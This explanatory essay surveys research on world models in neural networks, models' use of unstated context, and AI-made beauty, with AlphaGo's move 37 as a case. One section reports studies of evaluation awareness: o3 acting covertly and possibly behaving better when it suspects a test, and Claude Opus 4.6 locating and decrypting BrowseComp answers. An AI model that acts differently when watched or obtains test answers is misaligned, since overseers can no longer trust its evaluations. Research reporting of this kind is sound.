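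### Orbits and Newton's law

Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be because he had found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that also applies to tides and falling apples. Under this law, the gravitational force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them (*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂/*r*²). In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that could predict orbits, as Kepler could, had also learned Newton's law.

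The researchers simulated 10 million sequences of planets orbiting a sun and trained a network with 109 million weights to predict the next positions. Its predictions on new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. They then trained the network further on a few examples to output the force on a planet instead of its position. A network that already worked with masses, distances and forces should need few examples to do this, just as someone who knows Newton's law needs few measurements to apply it to a new planet.

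The network's force predictions were poor. The researchers took its predictions for five different samples of solar systems and ran a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. The program found a different formula each time, and none was Newton's. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), in which the force does not depend on distance. When the researchers gave a simple method the true masses and positions and repeated the procedure, the program recovered the correct law every time.

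A light planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the network could not have learned it from positions, which could make the task unfair. To address this, the researchers included two known forces from every test system in the training examples, leaving the network to work out how force varies with distance. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the network failed again.

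But Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure to how the network received its data. The earlier researchers had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. An untrained network has no information about which bins are next to each other. Liu and Sanborn's group found that even after training, the tokens gave only a rough picture of space, in which a circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds. The network therefore couldn't measure distance accurately and had little chance of finding a law that depends on it.

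Liu and colleagues therefore supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. Networks trained this way learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When the researchers also restricted a network to the most recent positions, it could no longer fit a curve to the whole orbit, and its activations came to represent forces, as in Newton's account. Both kinds of network predict orbits, so the predictions alone don't show which method a network uses. This is good evidence that networks of this general type can learn the law, but weaker evidence that they would find an unknown one, since the researchers chose the restriction knowing that Newton's equations need only the recent past.

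### An opponent that looks for illegal moves

Tests on typical cases can miss rare failures. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) looked for failures in chess. They called a network sound if it never follows a legal sequence of moves with an illegal move. This standard needs no cut-off like the 1% in the taxi study, because one illegal move is enough to fail.

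Researchers trained 24 networks on lists of chess moves. Some learned from games played by people or strong chess programs, others from random legal play. Some were trained to predict the full range of legal moves, and some also had to report the position of every piece. On test games, the networks with the largest training sets chose legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. If errors were independent, a network with 99.98% accuracy would make 75 moves without an illegal one in more than 98% of games.

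Then Balogh and Jelasity matched each network against an opponent that tries to make it play an illegal move instead of trying to win. On each turn, the opponent chooses the legal move after which the network gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. None of the 24 networks was sound. The opponent forced an illegal move in 97% of games against a network trained on 10 million random games.

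A network trained on 16 million human games from the website Lichess did much better at first, and the opponent succeeded in just under 40% of games. But those games began with ten moves taken from the network's training data. When they began with 20 random legal moves instead, the opponent succeeded in 67% of games, and with 60 random moves, in 86%. The network had seemed to have learned the rules partly because its sensible moves led to positions like those in its training data.

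Illegal moves rise sharply when the opening is unfamiliar, and the difficulty of the test doesn't explain this. The network has to work from a list of moves, like someone playing blindfold, and people who play blindfold sometimes attempt illegal moves too, so some errors are to be expected in any game. Many of the networks also became unreliable very suddenly once a game went past 150 moves, the longest in their training data, even though the rules of chess stay the same.

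The study also complicates the lesson from Othello. Balogh and Jelasity could read the position of the pieces from the networks' last layer, but the choice of move seemed to depend on it very little. In one test, the opponent tried to make the readable board as inaccurate as possible. When a network trained on one of the larger sets then played an illegal move, the board read from its own activations showed the move to be illegal more than 80% of the time. Finding a board in one network therefore does not prove that another network uses the board it represents. But this does not overturn the experiments on Othello-GPT, where changing the represented board did change the moves. Li and colleagues altered the activations from the middle of the network onwards, and by the last layer a network may have already finished using the board.

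### What a capable agent must contain

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a predictive model of its environment. The proof starts from what an agent can do, whereas the experiments above all start with a network and look for a model inside it. The theorem limits the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model, and that an agent could behave intelligently by responding to what it senses without representing the world internally.

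"World model" has several meanings, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out. In the Othello work, it mostly means a representation of the current state, such as which squares are black. Richens and colleagues use it to mean something that predicts the probability of each possible result of each action in each situation.

They assume an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent has at least two actions to choose from, always knows the current state and does not act at random. Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the workshop, then fetch the tool, then repair the machine", or a choice between such sequences. Two numbers describe the agent's ability. The depth, *n*, is the largest number of sub-goals it can handle.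 The failure rate, δ, limits how far it can fall short of the best possible agent, so with δ = 0.1 it succeeds at least 90% as often as the best agent.

The proof works by offering the agent choices. For example, a robot might face a sticky door that opens on only 30% of pushes. Its goal is for the door to open either at most *k* times in 100 pushes or more than *k* times, and its first action must show which outcome it is going for. A competent robot will choose "more than *k*" if *k* is 10 and "at most *k*" if *k* is 60. An observer can raise *k* step by step, note where the robot switches, and work out that the door opens about 30% of the time. The robot's choices contain this information even if its memory doesn't store the number 0.3 anywhere.

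If *P* is the true probability that an action has a certain result, the estimate recovered in this way differs from *P* by at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With *P* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 at a depth of 51 and about 0.01 at a depth of 5,001. An agent that can carry out longer plans must therefore have a more accurate model, even if it fails often. But the guarantee is weak for rare events. If *P* is only 0.01, the bound at a depth of 51 is about 0.02, twice the probability itself, so the agent might have learned nothing about that event. This fits the taxi results well, since a network could navigate very well on ordinary days without having learned what follows a wrong turn.

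Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not contain such a model. In a small experiment with 20 states and five actions, they recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals, although the theorem does not cover such agents. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment.

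The theorem doesn't establish that capable language models contain a model of the world. It applies to a system only if the system can achieve the required range of goals, which someone would have to show separately. It also matters which environment the goals are in. Dubois describes a language model as an agent whose world is the text so far and whose only action is to add a token. That action always makes the text one token longer, so a perfect model of this world would contain nothing about doors or taxis. One of the theorem's assumptions also fails, because the text only grows and the model can never return to an earlier state.

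The theorem becomes more relevant when a language model controls a robot or operates software over many steps. Even then, Richens and colleagues note that it proves only that the information exists in the agent's choices, not that the agent uses it to plan.

### Real, partial and unreliable

These results are consistent with each other, because training changes the weights only as far as it helps to predict the training data. Predicting random legal moves in Othello depends on the colours of the discs, so Othello-GPT learned to represent them. A network trained only on shortest routes gets no examples of a taxi that has gone the wrong way, so training doesn't correct its errors about what to do next.

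In a 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues took a network that had learned to predict Othello moves and trained it further to output the whole board. It often got squares wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the right one. The network had retained enough of the board to predict moves, but had lost distinctions that didn't affect which moves were allowed.

More varied training usually helps. In the taxi study, random wandering produced by far the best response to detours. Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in Othello: a network trained on random games played almost perfectly after forced detours, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. Expert players avoid most positions, so their games leave much of the board's behaviour untouched. (Balogh and Jelasity found a less simple pattern in chess, where larger training sets helped consistently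 but random games did not always beat human ones.)

A coherent picture and a set of associations can also overlap. Both the orbit study and the chess study cite a 2024 LessWrong forum post, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, which argues that the network works out its board with many separate rules, each good for some positions. This is compatible with the interventions by Li and colleagues. Many narrow rules can together fill in a board that later layers use, but the board will be wrong wherever the rules don't apply.

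People's pictures of the world have gaps of this kind too. In 1978 the psychologists Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe found that people tend to place Reno, Nevada, north-east of San Diego, California, when it is north-west. They seem to reason that Nevada is east of California, a good rule that fails here. Nobody would say that they ignore geography. But a driver who makes this mistake can read a road sign, whereas the taxi networks had only the directions so far.

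Whether premise 2 holds therefore depends on the case. On an ordinary trip, a taxi network's next turn depends on its current location, which the directions never state. A few turns after a detour, the same network may behave as though its turns no longer depended on its location, much as the premise would predict. The weights are the same in both cases, so blindness to context isn't the fixed property of the system that premise 2 takes it to be.

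### From small networks to large ones

The chess and orbit networks have around 100 million weights, and the largest taxi network has 1.5 billion. Commercial language models have hundreds of billions and learn from far more varied data. Two findings still apply to networks of any size. Learning to predict the next token can produce a representation that a network uses, because this has happened at least once. Accuracy on familiar cases cannot establish coherence, because the random player of the disc-dropping game is accurate without having a coherent picture of the game.

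These networks' failure rates do not carry over to large models, because depth, the form of the input and the variety of the training data all changed the results, sometimes dramatically, and large models differ in all three. A large model's training data may describe the same street in a guidebook, a novel and a police report, which gives training more chances to correct an inconsistency. But ordinary life, unlike chess, has no complete set of rules, so researchers can't list every legitimate continuation of a conversation and check a model against the list.

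Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap when they tested language models on a small puzzle with complete rules. Three people sit in three seats, and each statement narrows down who sits where. When the statements settled the whole arrangement, GPT-4 solved every puzzle. The researchers then gave it two different sets of statements that left the same arrangements possible, and asked which further statements each set allowed. GPT-4 treated the two sets alike only 21% of the time. The highest rate among the eight models tested was 53%, from the 110-billion-weight version of Qwen 1.5.

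Size alone did not seem to close the gap. Llama-3 solved 85% of the puzzles with 8 billion weights and 98% with 70 billion, but its consistency rose only from 18% to 25%. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better, especially if they write out the possible arrangements before answering.

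## Do models take the situation into account?

In February 2026 a short question spread on social media. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks a chatbot whether to walk or drive. They should drive, because the car has to be at the car wash to be cleaned. The question leaves this out, and the short distance suggests walking. Almost any model would confirm that the car has to be there if asked, so the question tests whether a model uses that fact when it isn't stated.

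In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model the car wash question ten times for Opper, a company that sells access to AI models. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, chose driving every time. GPT-5 chose it seven times, and 33 models never did. The question is also harder for people than it looks. Of 10,000 people who had to pick "drive" or "walk", only 71.5% picked "drive".

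Wunderlich concluded that the right answer was inaccessible to the 33 models that always failed. But one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, recommended walking even though it had mentioned the decisive fact, writing that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash. Some right answers also rested on poor reasoning. Sonar Pro, from the search company Perplexity, recommended driving in some runs on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution.

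### Changing one fact

A model that has learned to treat driving as the safe answer will pass the car wash test without taking the car into account. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses pairs of questions. If the person is going to the car wash to buy a gift card, the car can stay at home, and a model that still answers "drive" was not relying on the right fact. Such pairs directly test whether a model ignores a fact, in the sense used so far.

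They wrote 100 pairs of everyday choices in which a small edit reverses the best action. In one pair, the edit changes "couch" to "lamp", which turns a load too heavy to carry into one that isn't. At least four of five human raters had to agree on the best action in each version. The score, called selectivity, is

*S* = *P*(cautious option when the fact applies) − *P*(cautious option when it does not),

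where the cautious option is the one that respects the unstated fact, such as driving. A model that always responds correctly scores 1, and one that ignores the fact scores 0, even if it always says "drive". The table shows five of the results.

| | Cautious when necessary | Cautious when unnecessary | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
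| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

If premise 2 were true of these systems, their selectivity would be close to zero. The lowest score among the ten models was 0.41, and the best model matched the human raters. The human score is inflated, though, because the same ratings were used to choose which pairs to keep.

All ten models also chose the cautious option too often when nothing required it. Questions like the original one can't reveal this error, so they make models look better than they are. Claude Opus 4.6 was the only model that never missed a necessary precaution, but it came fourth in selectivity.

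Most of the opposite errors involved something that had to be at the destination, as in the original question. On those items the models chose the cautious option 73% of the time when it was necessary, compared with at least 92% for other kinds of unstated fact. When the question was whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

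To find the reason, Li and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres in seven openly available models and compared the results with a trip to a coffee shop. Distance should make no difference to someone who realises that the car has to be at the car wash. In the models, though, the need for the car was one influence among others. Their preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way for both errands, and the car wash only shifted it somewhat towards driving. Six of the seven preferred walking to the car wash at short range and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving there at every distance, but it only weakly preferred walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

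These measurements used the probability of an immediate answer, with no written reasoning. In Wunderlich's test, which also required the model to give reasons, GPT-OSS-120B was right once in ten attempts. The same model can pass or fail on the same fact depending on how researchers ask for the answer.

### Wording and time to think

Small changes in wording have large effects on accuracy. For another set of questions, Li and colleagues wrote 19 scenarios with a strong, medium or weak misleading cue, such as a car wash "literally 50 meters" from the door or one about two miles away. Across 14 models, average accuracy rose from 70% with the strong cue to 84% with the weak one.

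Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tried to fix the car wash failure in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by adding instructions, testing each version 20 times. The model never answered the bare question correctly. Adding details about the user's car, including where it was parked, raised the success rate to 30%. Telling the model to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result before concluding raised it to 85%. Jo attributes this to stating the goal first, which makes the missing requirement explicit.

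That may be right, but Jo tested only the version in which driving is correct. An instruction that made the model favour driving in every case would have produced the same improvement. There is reason to suspect this, because Li and colleagues found that telling GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions before answering raised its score by nine points on their earlier, looser set of questions but slightly lowered its selectivity on the careful pairs.

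There is less evidence on whether reasoning before answering helps. In Wunderlich's test, the version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before it answers was right eight times out of ten, while the version that answers directly was never right. The difference is large, but it comes from 20 answers to one question. Li and colleagues found that adding the instruction "think step by step" changed the selectivity of four models by little more than 0.01. At least one of the four, DeepSeek R1, always writes out its reasoning, so the instruction may have been redundant.

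### Irrelevant and very long input

The car wash question contains one misleading number, and many real requests contain more. In 2023, Freda Shi and colleagues at Google showed that adding a single irrelevant sentence to a school arithmetic problem could sharply reduce the accuracy of models at the time. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 recent models on 1,145 requests that look like planning problems but can't succeed, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or paying with a photograph of banknotes. Each request included figures that could prompt a calculation.

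Claude Opus 4.7 did best, rejecting the impossible plan in 55% of cases, while eight of the 12 models did so in fewer than 30%. The researchers deliberately kept requests that had already made a model fail, so these rates don't represent everyday use. Two other findings depend less on that selection. Models did worse with more irrelevant figures, and they often mentioned the obstacle but carried on. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, pointed out the problem but still completed the task in 44% of cases, and refused in 27%. When Wu and colleagues asked about the obstacle without the surrounding task, models that had just failed usually answered correctly.

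Extra instructions can distract a model even when they are not meant to mislead. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Jo's method worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in all 100 attempts when it was the only instruction. The method was also tested inside two longer sets of instructions, of the kind companies use in products. It succeeded in none of 20 attempts with the first set and six of 20 with the second. With the second set, seven answers mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, but only two of those recommended driving.

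Long documents cause a related problem. In a 2025 test called NoLiMa, Ali Modarressi and colleagues hid a sentence in a long text saying, for example, that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House. They then asked which character had been to Dresden. The question and the sentence share no distinctive words, so the model has to supply the fact that the opera house is in Dresden. GPT-4o answered about 99% of such questions correctly in short texts but only about 70% in texts of 32,000 tokens, well within its context window. Newer models may do better, but a large context window evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will connect the text in it with facts it learned in training.

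### Implied meaning

People often leave the main point of a remark unsaid. If someone is asked "Did you leave fingerprints?" and replies "I wore gloves", they mean no. Laura Ruis and colleagues tested models on exchanges like this in 2022. Models trained only to predict text did little better than guessing, but those further trained to follow instructions did much better. In a later version of the study, GPT-4 came close to the human average of 86% when it was given a few examples and wrote out its reasoning.

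*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) cites a 2024 study by James Strachan and colleagues in which GPT-4 matched or exceeded people at understanding indirect requests. The study also tested GPT-4 on stories about social blunders. In one, a woman tells a friend that the curtains in her new home are horrible, unaware that the friend has just bought them. GPT-4 usually declined to say whether the woman knew, because the story didn't settle it. But when the researchers asked which was more likely, it answered correctly, which showed that it could make the inference and had been too cautious to state it.

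Llama 2 had the opposite problem. It appeared to beat people at spotting these blunders, but further tests showed that it tended to answer that the speaker was unaware regardless of the story. As with the cautious models in the car wash study, only comparing two versions revealed the bias.

### Other people's beliefs

Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel. The standard test, from the early 1980s, is about a boy called Maxi who knows there is chocolate in the blue cupboard. While he is out, his mother moves it to the green one. A child who understands that Maxi has a false belief will say he will look in the blue cupboard. In the original study, none of the three-year-olds gave this answer, but 86% of the oldest group, aged six to nine, did.

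Language models have had mixed results on this test. Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-4 solved 75% of such tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. Tomer Ullman then made small changes to the stories. In one, a transparent bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Models still predicted that a person who looked at the bag would believe the label. Strachan and colleagues found that people also make more mistakes on the altered stories, but the increase was larger for models.

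Hu and colleagues trace much of the dispute to two definitions of theory of mind. A model meets the first if its answers match people's, and the second only if it reaches those answers by the same kind of computation. They compare this to multiplication, where someone could answer every question on a test by looking up stored products but be unable to multiply a new pair of numbers. Kosinski's results are evidence that models meet the first definition, and Ullman's are evidence that they don't meet the second, so both can be correct. Hu and colleagues think researchers should test for the second.

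They also warn that tests can overstate or understate a model's ability. Developers may train a model on examples it previously failed, which improves its score without changing its method. A model might also fail the transparent bag story because it handles transparency badly, which is a fault in its grasp of physics. Turning a scene into text can also mislead, because details that an onlooker would disregard seem important once they are written down. A story that says Sam can't smell what is in the bag may suggest that she has to rely on the label.

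Premise 2 is about behaviour, so models that give the same answers as people count against it, provided those answers depend on what the character saw. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, tested this in 17 openly available models. They used 12 stories in 16 versions each, and the character sees somebody move the object in only half of the versions. The final sentence says where the character "thinks" the object is or where they "go to get" it, and the model's prediction is the location to which it assigns the higher probability. The table shows how often the largest version of OLMo 2, with 32 billion weights, was right after its main training.

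| | Character "thinks" it is in… | Character "goes to get" it from… |
|---|---|---|
| Did not see the move | 98% | 83% |
| Saw the move | 35% | 75% |

With "thinks", the model usually chose the old location whether or not the character had seen the object move. It was therefore right in 98% of the stories in which the character did not see the move, above the human average of 83%, but in only 35% of those in which the character did. Selectivity, calculated as in the car wash study, is 0.33 with "thinks" and 0.58 with "goes to get", so the model's answers depended less on what the character saw when the wording was "thinks".

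Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the model learned this from ordinary usage. People tend to write "she thinks it's in the cupboard" when it is somewhere else, and "she knows" when she is right. In a smaller version of OLMo 2, the researchers found a direction in the activations that separates the two wordings. Adding or subtracting it shifted the model's answers largely as this explanation predicts. The word "thinks" affects people similarly but much less strongly.

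The larger of the 17 models did better when the belief was false but worse when it was true. Training models to follow instructions helped somewhat with false beliefs when the wording was "goes to get", while training them to reason hurt performance in those cases. The study didn't test any commercial models, but its results are another reason to doubt that more reasoning always makes a model more sensitive to the situation.

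### Information that goes unused

Everything so far depends on facts from training, but a model may also have to learn how a new situation works from the prompt. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. They assigned unrelated words, such as "city" and "wing", to the squares of a hidden grid, then gave models a prompt listing the words passed on a long walk across it. As the walk went on, the models' activations for words on neighbouring squares grew more alike, until distances between activations reflected distances on the grid.

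The models then saw examples of a simple rule, such as going from each word to the one two squares below it, and had to apply the rule to another word. Four openly available models did this correctly about 40% of the time at best. Several did much better when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so learning the rule was not the main obstacle. Lepori and colleagues call the internal grid "inert", meaning that researchers can detect it but the model makes little use of it. The chess networks that represented the board but still played illegal moves had a similar fault.

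More advanced models also had this problem. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Turning off written reasoning lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores but sometimes raised those of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, found a partial remedy. They showed each model worked examples from other grids, with the words in different places, before giving it the test grid. Accuracy rose in all nine models. A probe could recover the test grid from the activations equally well with or without the examples, so the examples had not improved the model's representation of the grid.

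The researchers erased the grid information from the model's activations and compared the damage to its answers with the damage from erasing an unrelated part of the same size. Erasing the grid information did more harm when the model had worked examples. With the examples, the grid information was also represented along a different set of directions in the activations, where later stages of the calculation seem better able to use it.

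Supplying the right examples can therefore get a model to use what it already represents, without changing its weights. But somebody had to know which examples to supply, and a person asking about a car wash will not usually include worked answers about other errands. Unlike Dennett's robots, which could not pick out the relevant facts, these models had already extracted the relevant structure, but it had too little influence on what they did.

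### Recognising a test

Researchers rarely tell a model that it is being tested. To respond differently in a test, the model has to pick up clues about who wrote the prompt and why. That is closer to what people mean by grasping a situation than anything in the car wash question. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models how likely each was to be a test. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would give the test the higher rating about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

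In September 2025, Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, and OpenAI published a study of whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. They had trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for example by secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. Covert actions fell from 13% of test cases to 0.4%, but o3 also mentioned more often in its written reasoning that it might be in a test. Further experiments indicated that o3 acted covertly less often when its reasoning treated the situation as a test and more often when it did not. The researchers therefore could not rule out that some of the improvement came from recognising tests.

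In March 2026, Anthropic described a more dramatic case, in which Claude Opus 4.6 was taking BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. On two of the 1,266 questions, the model searched at length without success, then inferred that the question probably came from a test, worked out which test, and found and decrypted the answers. This correct and specific suspicion guided a long series of actions.

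Most of this evidence has less impressive explanations. Tests often have tidy plots, invented companies and convenient temptations, and models have read about many published tests during training. A model could therefore associate certain features with the word "test" without working out anyone's purpose. Remarks such as "this may be a test" could also become a habit, which is why Needham's comparison with real conversations matters. These explanations make the ability less sophisticated, but the model is still sensitive to its situation, much as people can recognise an exam by its rows of desks. However, a model that relies on features like tidy plots will be wrong when a real situation looks staged or a test looks ordinary.

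### Where models are reliable

The dinner message about Mum required four kinds of context, and the evidence that models take context into account is strongest for background facts. On carefully matched pairs, the best models of 2026 apply unstated everyday facts about as selectively as people do. They are much less reliable when something has to be brought along, or when numbers and long instructions distract from the decisive fact.

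Models also seem good at understanding common kinds of implied meaning, including what a speaker wants, though most of the evidence comes from 2024 or earlier. They are worse at inferring what another person believes, at least in the case of openly available models, whose answers can depend more on a verb than on what the person saw. A model can sometimes infer from the prompt what kind of exchange it is in, but it may fail to use a structure it has learned from the prompt.

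## Does making something beautiful require a grasp of context?

Snowflakes are beautiful, and they form through little more than temperature, moisture and the shape of the water molecule. So beauty does not always need a maker that grasps anything. But premise 4 is about what a machine needs to make beautiful things, so a closer test is a picture that a computer draws by repeating one line of arithmetic.

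### The Mandelbrot set

Choose a number *c*, start with *z* at zero, and keep squaring *z* and adding *c*:

*z* → *z*² + *c*

With *c* = 1, the sequence runs 0, 1, 2, 5, 26 and grows without limit. With *c* = −1, it runs 0, −1, 0, −1, 0 and keeps alternating. The Mandelbrot set consists of every *c* for which the sequence stays within some limit, so it contains −1 but not 1.

The set makes a picture because *c* can be a complex number, which has two parts and so marks a point on a plane. One part is an ordinary number, and the other is a multiple of *i*, a number whose square is −1. With *c* = *i*, the sequence goes 0, *i*, −1 + *i*, −*i* and then back to −1 + *i*, so *i* is in the set. A program paints each point black if its sequence has not escaped after, say, 1,000 steps. Once *z* is more than 2 away from zero, the sequence is certain to escape, so the program can stop and usually colours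 the point according to how many steps this took.

The result is a heart-shaped body with discs attached, surrounded by spirals, filaments and tiny near-copies of the whole. Magnifying the edge always reveals more detail. Benoit Mandelbrot studied the set by computer at IBM in 1980, and in 1986 the mathematician Heinz-Otto Peitgen and the physicist Peter Richter published pictures of it in their book *The Beauty of Fractals*.

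The program ignores broad context completely, since nothing in it depends on who will look at the picture or on the seahorses and lightning that people see in it. Informed judges value the pictures, so the program produces something beautiful in the sense used here, and the part of premise 4 about beauty is false as a general claim.

A defender can reply that people did the artistic work. They chose the formula and the colours, and they searched the edge for the best places to magnify, since most of the plane is solid black or a smooth band of colour. This is a good point about the pictures in the book, but it is less convincing about the outline of the set, which nobody designed. The reply also changes the claim from "code cannot produce beauty" to "beauty needs people to find and enjoy it", which is just as true of sunsets.

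But the example doesn't settle whether other kinds of beauty need a broader grasp of context. Unlike a pattern, an elegy has to be about something, and a poet who didn't know that the dead man hated lilies might spoil it by filling it with them.

### Move 37

Go is a useful intermediate case because a move can be good or bad as well as pretty. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more of the board. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo placed a black stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to a white stone on the fourth. Players traditionally avoided such moves because they let the opponent take solid territory along the side.

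Fan Hui, a professional who had lost 5–0 to an earlier version of the program, at first thought the move odd, but then changed his mind. The Loop's *The sadness and beauty of watching Google's AI play Go* (2016) reproduces a passage in which he tells a *Wired* reporter, "I've never seen a human play this move," and keeps repeating the word "beautiful". Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* quotes a professional commentator who also found "a great beauty" in the game's opening.

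AlphaGo used two neural networks, as Google DeepMind explains. The policy network gives each possible next move a probability, and the value network predicts the winner from a given position. Engineers first trained the policy network to predict the moves of strong human players. AlphaGo then played millions of games against itself, and the value network learned from those games which positions tend to lead to a win.

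During a match, the program explores possible continuations. In the design that DeepMind published, it keeps choosing to explore the move with the highest total of

average result so far + *k* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*).

Here *P* is the policy network's probability for the move, *n* is how often the program has explored it, *N* is the total for all moves in that position, and *k* is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that a strong human would probably play and that the program has not explored much. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has explored most.

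AlphaGo's policy network estimated the chance of a human playing move 37 at about one in ten thousand. A move with a one in ten chance would have to be explored 999 times before its exploration bonus fell to the level where move 37 started. Move 37 was therefore a low priority in the search at first, and AlphaGo must have chosen it because the results looked good once it was explored. Bailey argues in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that the program must have learned the value of such a move by playing against itself, and that a second round of training with different random choices might never have found it.

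Experts found move 37 beautiful partly because it was strong and partly because, as Fan Hui puts it on Google Arts & Culture, it "goes against all conventional teaching". AlphaGo's goal was strength, and it got no credit for defying convention. Its policy network did hold a record of human habits, but the formula used that record to lower the priority of unusual moves, so AlphaGo would have found move 37 sooner if every textbook had recommended it. The history that made the move astonishing to people, if anything, made it harder for AlphaGo to find.

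### Who deserves the credit

AlphaGo's engineers wrote its code, but none of them played Go at Lee's level, and nobody told the program to make that move. This is a problem for Lovelace's view that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do. Thousands of human players also contributed to the move, because the engineers first trained the policy network on their games. Fan Hui and others then explained why the move was worth admiring.

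People chose the famous pictures of the Mandelbrot set after the computer had drawn them, and could throw the dull ones away. AlphaGo had to choose this move from more than 300 legal ones, with a clock running, and nobody could have discarded it if it had been bad. Selection by people therefore explains why this move is famous while hundreds of others from the match are not, but not why it was good.

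Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, calls AlphaGo's move 37 "a single creative play", though as the head of DeepMind he is hardly neutral. In the forum discussion *what was so great about move 37*, someone asks whether so much searching makes the move less creative. One answer is that searching made the discovery more probable, and that the question can't be answered until someone defines creativity. That seems right. Recognizing the move's beauty doesn't require such a definition, because a player can see it on the board without deciding how much credit AlphaGo deserves.

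In art made with current tools, much depends on how the artist works. Dorsen (2022), a theatre-maker who develops her own algorithms with programmers, found that writing code felt like any other way of making art, full of trial and error. Typing prompts into image generators felt more like playing a slot machine, because she couldn't tell what difference any word made. On her account, the artist does less of the work as the software makes more of the important decisions, and neither her algorithms nor the image generators need to understand what they produce.

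### Form and category

Formalists hold that beauty lies entirely in a work's perceptible features. The English critic Clive Bell argued in *Art* (1914) that only the combination of lines and colours matters in a picture, and that we need bring "nothing from life" to appreciate it. Two pictures that look exactly alike must then be equally beautiful, whoever or whatever made them. If Bell is right, a maker's grasp of context can affect a picture's beauty only by changing how it looks, and a process without that grasp might produce a picture that looks the same.

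The best-known reply is Kendall Walton's 1970 paper *Categories of Art*. Walton imagined a society that has no paintings but has an art form called guernicas. Every guernica has the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica*, but the surfaces vary, some with jagged peaks and others with rolling hills. Picasso's painting would count there as a perfectly flat guernica. We find it violent and full of movement, but people in that society might find it cold or lifeless, even though they would see the same colours and shapes.

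Walton explained the difference by sorting a work's features into three kinds, relative to a category. Standard features help place a work in the category, as flatness does for paintings. Variable features can differ from one member to another, as shapes do among paintings. Contra-standard features tend to disqualify a work, as a mechanical arm sticking out of a canvas would. For us, the flatness of *Guernica* is standard and its shapes are variable, so we notice the shapes. In the other society it is the reverse. He argued that a work's real aesthetic qualities are those it has when someone perceives it in the correct category.

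This explains move 37 better than Bell's view does. A stone on the fifth line looks like genius in the category of professional openings and like a mistake in a beginner's game, even though its shape is the same in both. Professionals have since studied Go programs closely and adopted many of their ideas, so a similar move would probably surprise them less today.

Formalists can answer that some beauty needs no category. For example, people who have never heard of complex numbers like pictures of the Mandelbrot set. A follower of Walton might reply that these people still see them as abstract pictures, and that the pictures are more impressive to someone who knows that one short formula produced them. Both observations seem true, which suggests that beauty depends on context more in some works than in others.

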